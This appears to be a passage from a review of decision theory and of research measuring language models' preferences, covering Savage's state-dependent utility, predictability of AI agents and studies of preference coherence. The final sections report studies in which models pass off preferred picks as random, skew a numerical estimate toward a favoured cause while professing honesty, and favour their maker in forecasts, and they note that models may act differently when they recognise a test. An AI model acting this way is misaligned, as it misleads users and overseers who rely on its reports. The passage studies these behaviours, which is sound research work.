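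Economists call a version of this difficulty the problem of *state-dependent utility*, where "state" means a condition of the world, not of the agent's memory. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities in a lottery as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents who must judge the probabilities themselves, deriving both their probabilities and their utilities from their choices between bets. However, the probabilities are unique only if one assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state of the world.

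Baccelli (2017) illustrates the problem in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* with the example of Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife is about to have an operation that will cure or kill her. She wants his honest opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to offer him bets on the result. Mr Smith thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but if she died, he would enjoy each dollar only half as much.

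| | She lives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Smith's probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| His utility for each dollar | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 1/2 |
| Alternative probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Alternative utility for each dollar | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Product | 1 | 1/2 |

A bet's expected utility is the dollars it pays in each state times the product for that state, summed over the states. The products are the same in both descriptions, so Mr Smith would make the same bets in either case. Savage's method assumes equal utilities, so it would lead us to conclude that he thinks his wife has a two-thirds chance of surviving.

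The same trick works with any positive numbers a(s). If we divide the utilities in each state s by a(s), multiply the state's probability by a(s), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, the agent's choices between bets stay the same. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that the probabilities are not unique when utility depends on events, and look to economic theory for a reason to select one set.

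In an extreme case, Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would no longer matter to him. He would then see no value in a bet that paid out only if she died, so anyone using Savage's method would conclude that he considers her death impossible.

Bets can reveal some kinds of state-dependence. Suppose the utility of x dollars to Mr Smith is x if she lives but √x if she dies, because grief would make him more cautious. He thinks she has a 10% chance of recovering completely within a week and a 50% chance of dying. A bet that pays $100 if she makes that recovery has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while one that pays $100 if she dies has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5. He therefore appears to consider the quick recovery more likely than her death when the prize is $100 and less likely when it is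 $9. This violates one of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist would notice that something was wrong.

The difference between beliefs and utilities matters for anyone who wants to change behaviour. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people find the belts uncomfortable, a better design may help. If they think that only reckless drivers have accidents, the government needs an information campaign.

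### Separating beliefs from utilities

Further choices can sometimes separate the two. The economist Drèze uses actions and new information that change the probabilities. To apply this method to Mr Smith, suppose he can also choose a second surgeon, whom he considers better. The decision theorist offers him a bonus of $1 if his wife lives and $2 if she dies, and asks him to choose between two coin tosses:

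| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | First surgeon, with the bonus | Second surgeon, no bonus |
| Second toss | First surgeon, no bonus | Second surgeon, with the bonus |

If Mr Smith is indifferent, the bonus must have the same expected utility with either surgeon. Since he thinks the surgeons give his wife different chances, this requires $1 if she lives to be worth as much to him as $2 if she dies. A dollar therefore has twice the utility if she lives. His bets with the first surgeon showed that the products of probability and utility were also in the ratio two to one, so he must think she is equally likely to live or die with that surgeon.

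The agent must face at least as many sets of probabilities as there are possible states. Drèze describes a sailor crossing the Atlantic who might meet no storm, suffer minor storm damage or lose the mast. Taking on a crew changes the chance of losing the mast in a storm but not the chance of a storm, while a weather forecast changes the chance of a storm. Together they vary the probabilities enough for the method to work, but neither does so alone. The method also assumes that the agent's action does not affect its preferences within each state. It would fail if choosing the second surgeon changed how much Mr Smith valued money after his wife's death.

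Mononen shows that the problem can also disappear for agents who do not maximise expected utility. For example, an agent might judge each insurance contract by its worst expected utility over all possible probabilities of injury. Such an agent will, if it can, buy enough insurance to be equally well off whether injured or healthy, so an observer can learn from its purchase which sums of money have equal utility in the two states. Mononen therefore calls the ambiguity a "knife-edge case" that arises from expected utility. This result helps only an observer who knows that the agent follows the worst-case rule. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use evidence of preferences beyond choices, such as hypothetical comparisons.

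### Predicting an AI system in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well an observer can predict an AI system's decisions without knowing its beliefs. They assume that the system maximises expected utility and that the observer can see the utility of each result, a number Y between 0 and 1. The observer does not know the system's *world model*, which is its beliefs about what causes what.

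Here, a *structural causal model* represents the agent's world model. It is a set of equations that calculate each variable from other variables and hidden factors. The model can also predict the effect of an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. The equations only have to match the system's behaviour, not its internal mechanism.

A system is *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for all the observed variables under every possible decision. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V is the set of observed variables and the hat marks the system's own model. Grounding may be a reasonable assumption if developers trained the system in that environment by reinforcement learning.

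Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A blood pressure indicator Z affects the result Y, where Y = 1 means the treatment works. Doctors are considering using the system for patients who take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table lists five equally common types of patient, whom neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The last four columns give two world models' predictions for patients on the second drug.

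| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual Y, treatment 0 | Usual Y, treatment 1 | Model 1, treatment 0 | Model 1, treatment 1 | Model 2, treatment 0 | Model 2, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

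The two models make the same predictions without the second drug, so both fit all the observations. With the drug, treatment 1 is better under model 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, while treatment 0 is better under model 2, by 0.8 to 0.4. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

The data still limit how strongly the AI can favour either treatment. The drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, whose Z is already 1, so any grounded model must predict their usual results. It can predict anything for the other three types. In the AI's model, treatment 1 therefore works for two to five of the five types, and treatment 0 for one to four. Bellot and colleagues call the expected utility of one treatment minus that of the other, under the AI's model, the *preference gap*. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour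 of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Without any data, both bounds would be −1.

Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision. For this, there must be another decision that is better under every world model that fits the data. If the observer can rule out all decisions but one, the system is *strongly predictable*. The medical AI is not even weakly predictable, because both bounds are negative.

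Their first theorem gives the exact condition for an intervention that sets Z to z, when the system sees context c before it decides. For each decision, let q be the probability that Z would have been z without the intervention, r the probability of that together with context c, and m the average utility when both hold. A grounded system is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions d and d\* for which

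m_d r_d / (r_d + 1 − q_d) > (m_d\* r_d\* + 1 − q_d\*) / (r_d\* + 1 − q_d\*).

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the system's model, and the second is the highest that d\* could have. The term 1 − q covers the cases in which Z would otherwise have had a different value. The data do not show what the intervention would do in those cases, so the condition counts them all as failures for d and successes for d\*. If the lowest value for d is still above the highest for d\*, the system will not choose d\*. The medical AI sees no context, so both denominators equal 1. With treatment 1 as d, the left-hand side is 0.4 and the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. The difference is the bound of −0.4 found above.

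Prediction is therefore easier when the intervention produces a condition that was already common. Suppose eight patients in ten had a Z of 1 without the second drug. Treatment 1 worked for seven of those eight, and treatment 0 worked for two. With the drug, treatment 1 would work for at least seven patients in ten. Treatment 0 would work for at most four, even if it helped both remaining patients. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

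Bellot and colleagues also recalculate the bounds in the original example for an observer who knows less. A bound above 0 would rule out a treatment, and a bound of −1 gives no information.

| What the observer knows | Gap in favour of treatment 1 | Gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and the drug sets Z to 1 | At least −0.4 | At least −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities are only approximately correct | At least −0.55 | At least −0.88 |
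| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when Y = 1 | At least −0.64 | At least −0.82 |
| The share of patients with Z = 1 rises to 90%, for unknown reasons | At least −0.55 | At least −1 |
| Something that affects Z has changed, but not how | At least −1 | At least −1 |

The third row matters most for assigning utility functions, because developers often cannot be sure that a system has adopted the objective they measure. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's own measure relates to Y, both bounds fall to −1 and the observer cannot rule anything out from behaviour. Data from several training environments or knowledge of which variables share hidden causes can tighten the bounds.

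Much of this uncertainty comes from limited testing. Watching the AI treat patients who take the second drug would show which treatment it prefers for them. This would not remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which remains even when the observer knows the whole policy.

Some of an AI's beliefs also cannot be inferred from its behaviour in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues count a decision about someone as fair in the AI's model if the model implies that the person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. They prove that the AI's behaviour can never show whether it intends to be fair in this sense.

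### Is there anything more to find?

*Interpretationism* is the philosophical view that an observer who knew how a system would behave in all circumstances, and had the best interpretation of that behaviour, would know everything about its beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett described the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and Bellot and colleagues note that this description helps people anticipate how bears will respond to a changing climate.

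Donald Davidson held that we can interpret people only by assuming that they are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption. For an interpretationist, being largely rational and having mostly true beliefs is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. On that view, "wants B and minimises" is just a bad description of someone who wants A.

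McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a mathematical framework, inspired by Dennett, that describes a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. To interpret the system, an observer imagines an environment that responds to its actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may be unable to detect. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success. The imagined environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and may be nothing like the real one.

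Every system has a permissible interpretation, even if it is only a trivial one in which success is impossible and all behaviour is equally good. For every system that does not act at random, we can also imagine an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one, because the slightest departure from it destroys all chance of success. This resembles the utility function of the twitching robot, but it attributes a strange belief to the system as well as a strange goal. So no test of behaviour alone can separate agents from other systems in this framework. The permissible interpretations of one system can also be entirely different in character, whereas a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

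The method depends only on behaviour, so it is implementation invariant. It also handles some changes of internal state, because an updated version of any permissible interpretation stays permissible as the system acts and receives new inputs. The update can be surprising because it mixes beliefs with goals. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. It enters environment X if it succeeds and Y if it fails, but it cannot tell which one it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Since only one success counts, the system should choose B. An observer who saw only the second step might conclude that the system believed it was in Y, although X is nine times as likely. For some systems with limited memory, no interpretation updates in this way.

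McGregor and colleagues acknowledge their framework cannot yet show which permissible interpretation is best. They suspect the answer will involve limits on the system's memory and other resources. Other philosophers look for evidence inside the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

Interpretationism is most convincing when the aim is to predict the system itself. All the pairs compatible with a complete policy give the same predictions, so an observer can use whichever is most convenient. The choice matters when a developer gives the reward function from one pair to a different planner, for example by training a new AI system to maximise it. If the old agent picks A, a new system with the first reward function in the opening table will also pick A, but one with the second will pick B. The developer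 therefore needs a reason other than the old agent's behaviour to prefer one interpretation.

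## Do a language model's choices fit a single utility function?

A single utility function can predict most of a language model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes. Its predictions are less accurate when researchers make those outcomes slightly stronger or weaker. Some changes to the question's format, such as adding a "no preference" option, can also change which function fits the model's choices.

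### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Language models are convenient to test because researchers can put thousands of choices to the same model and start each one with an empty context. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "You receive $10". Each question described two outcomes, A and B, and the model had to answer with one letter. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the two outcomes to balance any bias towards a letter. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm chose which to ask about, favouring pairs that seemed close in utility and outcomes it had rarely tried.

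A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose $10 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, a kayak has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and a horse has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 3.5.

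| Choice | Difference in means | Square root of summed variances | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over $10 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Horse over $10 | 1.2 | 2 | 73% |
| Horse over kayak | 0.2 | 2 | 54% |

The means serve as the utility function. For each pair, the formula predicts that the model will choose the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time, so it rules out cycles in which the model usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The horse has a higher mean than the kayak, but its utility also varies more, so the formula allows the model to choose the kayak over $10 more often than it chooses the horse over $10. The formula uses only 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome, to account for all 124,750 pairs.

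The fit improved with a model's general ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. More capable models chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities predicted their choices in new pairs more accurately. The utilities they assigned to lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled formed a cycle. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers can check whether coherence also grows with capability in newer models.

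Mazeika and colleagues also found values that no developer is likely to have intended. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed.

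A large exchange rate need not reflect a large difference in utility. If a is 1 for both countries, Japan's b must be about 2.3 higher for one life there to match ten in the United States, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If a is 0.3, a difference of about 0.7 is enough. When a is small, utility rises little with the number of lives, so even a small gap between countries produces a large ratio.

Whether these utilities guide a model's other behaviour, and whether they appear in its internal activations, are questions for the next two sections.

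### Improving an outcome step by step

A utility function for 500 statements implies nothing about how a model would rank a new one. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new statements. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a *ladder* of seven statements. Step 4 is the original outcome, steps 1 to 3 make it worse in one respect, and steps 5 to 7 make it better in the same respect. For example, a ladder about a recession could run from a very deep recession to a very mild one.

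Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers picked out 35 for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders by comparing the steps in pairs, ranking all seven at once, and judging whether each step changed only the intended property. The 100 ladders that survived all three audits went into the experiment. The third audit was lenient because Ajayi and colleagues rejected a ladder only on strong evidence of a flaw. Only nine ladders passed it outright, and another 115 were inconclusive but stayed eligible.

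Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements on other topics, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and comparison statement. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve *strictly monotone* if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The rates 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 pass, but they would fail if the fifth were 0.45.

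The table shows the percentage of each model's 3,000 curves that passed, with and without written reasoning before the answer. It also shows the percentage with a statistically significant upward trend, which a curve can have despite small reversals.

| Model | Strictly monotone, no reasoning | Strictly monotone, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
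| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 | – | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – | 81.5 | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – | 83.6 | – |
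| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | – | 87.4 | – |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. Nano with reasoning did better than the standard model without it, and Mini beat the larger standard model both with and without reasoning. This is evidence against a simple rule that coherence grows with scale, but developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning did not help every model. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's pass rate fell by almost nine points with reasoning.

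Pass rates also varied by topic. With reasoning, they averaged 89% for ladders about life and species, 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that, on contested subjects, models reproduce disagreements in their training data. The evidence for this is thin, because the final set had only three ladders on personal freedom and one on religion.

### How much a failed curve shows

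Strict monotonicity is a demanding test because a single reversal in six steps fails a curve. If reversals occurred independently, a pass rate of 41.3%, as for the standard GPT-5.4 without reasoning, would mean a reversal at about 14% of steps. Mini's pass rate of 74.3% with reasoning would mean a reversal at about 5%. Both pass rates are far above chance, since seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries on average.

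Chance could produce some reversals. Suppose a model's true probability of choosing the ladder statement rises from 50% to 55% between two steps. With 20 independent trials at each step, the observed win rate would still fall about three times in ten. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model nearly always give its most probable answer. Most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so sampling error is unlikely to explain all the failures.

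The test is also too easy in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A flat curve can be sensible, as when a model prefers saving a child to every step of a ladder about a household gadget, but it is weak evidence that the model puts the steps in order. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the fewest upward trends. Reasoning reduced the share of upward trends in all six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter curves.

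Models do respond to the steps on their less strict measures. Curves that never reverse direction fit the win rates closely, with an average R² of 0.93, although falling curves can score as well as rising ones on this measure. On average, 77% of curves had a significant upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a formula to 80% of each ladder's comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model had chosen the ladder statement and one in which it had not, the formula scored the first higher about 92% of the time, compared with 66% after they shuffled the steps.

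When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they also chose the one intended to be better 97% of the time on average. Suppose a model prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to saving a museum, and saving the museum to step 5. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. But a win rate that falls from 84% to 73% creates no cycle, and a Thurstonian utility function can produce exactly this drop, as the kayak and the horse in the first table show. Only reversals that cross 50% count against such a function, but strict monotonicity also counts those that don't as failures.

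This also helps to explain how a model can pass Mazeika and colleagues' tests and fail this one. Three statements drawn at random from a varied list, such as an asteroid impact, a kayak and $10, will often be far apart in utility, so a rough ranking is enough to avoid most cycles among them. Adjacent steps of a ladder are close together, so the same rough ranking will often put them in the wrong order relative to a third statement. The original list also lacked the extra steps, so a utility function could fit every choice on that list without determining the utilities of those steps. GLM-4.5 Base's results on the two kinds of test differed widely. The position of a step helped to predict the model's choices on 99 of the 100 ladders, but only 10.1% of its curves were strictly monotone.

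### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model's inconsistent choices come from several consistent rankings. Each time it chooses, the model in effect draws one ranking and follows it. The combined choices can then form cycles, as the three company directors' majority votes did in an earlier section.

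Researchers had seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) choose between items in four areas, with 50 items in each: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They first tested whether a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item could explain the answers. Under such a ranking, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The answers violated this condition more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

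The horse beats the kayak 54% of the time and the kayak beats $10 84% of the time, but the horse beats $10 only 73% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues' formula can fit this result because it lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes. Majority cycles are more serious, because no set of means and variances can produce them. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

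A mixture of up to five rankings predicted new pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The number of rankings required varied by subject. Gemma 4 31B's choices required one for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes.

If these rankings are real, the model's preferences depend on a hidden state that can change from one answer to the next. But Chawla and colleagues found similar patterns in answers to factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among American cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Conflicting values cannot explain that difference, so they may not explain all the inconsistency in moral choices either. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like multiple rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred.

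A single utility function works better in some narrow areas. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different expected returns m and standard deviations s, both in percent. They described each model's choices with the function

V = m − β(s² + m²),

where a larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 16% and 40%. With Qwen 3 8B's β of about 0.003, the values are 7.1 and 10.4, so it should choose the second. With Ministral 3 8B's β of about 0.011, they are 4.8 and −4.4, so it should choose the first. For the seven open-weight models, this function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly they favoured one option.

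All 12 models respected dominance by favouring investments with higher returns and lower risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles. Their main failure came when Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the first two. This often changed the odds that a model would choose one of the original two over the other. The order of the models' preferences was more stable than the strength of those preferences, so the effect matters most when two options are nearly equal.

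### Order and wording

Many models favour an option because of its position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts. The order of the texts decided 8% to 84% of the choices in a run, with a median of 40%. But in *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models choosing among ten responses to cultural dilemmas showed only a slight preference for the first position.

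Mazeika and colleagues argue that models choose by position when they are indifferent between two options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders treats "always A" as a 50–50 choice between the options, and this improved the fit of the utility functions for many models. Consistent with this, Buchanan and Foster found that many models strongly favoured one position when two investments were identical.

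The averaged result could reflect either indifference or a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The prices of $1,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to tell which. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should choose the money in both orders at $3,100. If it still answered "A" both times, it might have a gap, or it might be insensitive to small amounts.

GPT-4o's overall ranking changed little when the questions were presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. However, the correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes can be high even if outcomes close in utility, such as lives in different countries, shift relative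 to one another.

Unrelated or neutral text before a question may also have little effect on a model's choices, though the evidence is imprecise. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), neutral passages changed average choices by −0.5 to +7.9 percentage points, depending on the topic. Every confidence interval included zero, but large effects remain possible. For neutral passages about work, the interval for choosing remote work ran from −2.2 to +16.6 points.

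### Answer formats and neutral options

Position bias is systematic, but researchers can cancel much of it by showing the options in both orders and averaging the answers. Other changes to a question's format shift the answers in ways that averaging does not remove. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models survey questions and reversed the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

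They also had models judge job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles. The results for some styles changed when the prompt asked for separate ratings instead of a direct comparison, or told the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking for reasoning before the rating caused the largest shift. Asking for reasoning can therefore change which options a model favours as well as how consistently it favours them.

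The clearest result comes from a test of the exchange rates between human lives, in which Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one. An agent that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones would have a clear preference between equal numbers of Japanese and American lives, so the two formats imply different utility functions.

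Neutral answers are common in other tests. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Evidence on the effect of offering neutral options is mixed. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that in tests of social bias, adding a neutral option rarely changed preferences by more than five percentage points. Models that still gave definite answers showed much the same pattern as before, but GPT-4o gave no definite answers about countries. *GYROval* (2026) notes a dispute over whether forced choices exaggerate or weaken the values that models express in open-ended answers.

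Forcing a choice may turn indifference into an apparent preference, or a neutral option may hide a real tendency by letting the model give an answer its training favoured. The answers alone cannot show which explanation is right, but they help predict what a system will do. Forced choices are the more relevant evidence for a system that must allocate a scarce resource, because it has no neutral option, but they could be misleading for a chatbot that can decline to rank people.

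## Do preferences measured in one setting predict behaviour in another?

The preferences a language model shows in forced choices predict some of its other behaviour, such as the advice it gives, but they have mostly failed to predict how well it performs a task. Safety test results may also fail to predict behaviour in real use, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

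Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models would write better if good work led to an outcome they preferred. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes of four kinds: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals of various species, and enacting political policies. Zhou and Ackerman then used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to each model's choices, separately for each kind of outcome.

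On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. The rankings also made sense. Within a single religion, species or country, utility almost always rose with the number saved. On the list of animals, which included humans, all seven models ranked saving 60 humans highest and saving one cockroach among the bottom three.

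The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie.

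If the preferences worked as incentives, the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome should usually have won. It won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry counted | Share of wins | 95% interval |
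|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | Plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These controls show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could notice. Some of the variation was in length. The plea for effort made incident reports about 66 words longer, while a higher-ranked outcome added fewer than two words. The judges tended to favour longer reports.

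### What the null result rules out

Zhou and Ackerman tested several explanations for the missing effect. Small differences in utility did not seem to explain it, since the win rate did not rise steadily as the differences grew. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, at 57.3%, but the overall trend was not statistically significant. The models were also capable of writing better entries. Those written for high-ranked outcomes did no better than those written with the ordinary prompt, even though entries written after the plea for effort had easily beaten the ordinary ones. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

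A small effect, such as an advantage of one or two percentage points, would still fit the data. The judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 pairs, which left 3,865 for the main result. An effect one third as large as that of the plea for effort would have produced a win rate of about 59%, well outside the interval.

The result's implications for the models' objectives are less clear. If a model had no aversion to effort, it would do its best work for any prize it preferred to no prize. Saving one cockroach would then motivate it as much as saving 1,000 people, and utility theory would predict no difference between the two prompts. The plea for effort worked, which counts against this explanation, because a model already writing as well as it could would not have improved. But the plea may also have changed what the model treated as a good entry.

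The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. On the fitted scale, the two outcomes in a pair differed by about 2.2 units on average. If a model thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that winning will bring about the outcome, the difference in expected utility falls to about 0.002 units. Disbelief matters less in the forced choices, where the model only has to compare two outcomes.

The models wrote worse for harmful causes, so they do not simply ignore a prompt's description of the consequences. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and compared them with a prompt that mentioned no sponsor. The poorer writing could be a mild form of refusal, which a model might learn without weighing outcomes against each other. Training also teaches models to follow instructions, so a request for excellent work directly affects their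 writing, while a sponsor's plans may not.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports this for writing quality in the models they tested, which did not include the latest frontier models. A preference could still do harm by affecting something other than effort.

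### Advice, estimates and random picks

Preferences have had clearer effects when a model's answer itself favours one outcome over another. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the models' donation advice and refusal patterns matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Recommending a charity, like the forced choices that reveal preferences, involves picking one option over another, which doing a task well does not require.

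In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models picked the higher-rated activity more often than the other, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. They mostly presented these picks as random.

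In another task, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had a bet with a friend, and money would go to a good cause or a bad one depending on which side of a threshold the estimate fell. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that would fund the good cause. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. In the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, then to 41 million and finally to 36 million, with repeated statements that it was honest.

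Claude models also gave a lower probability that an AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, Claude's maker, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google.

Only the leisure activities provide a strict test of whether preferences carry over, because Betley and colleagues measured preferences for them separately. They inferred the moral and pro-Anthropic values largely from the same answers those values are supposed to explain. They also note that many of the biases were small, and that they do not assume a model pursues these values everywhere. For example, an instruction to grade fairly removed a bias in how Anthropic's coding agent graded other models' answers, but did not remove the bias in OpenAI's agent.

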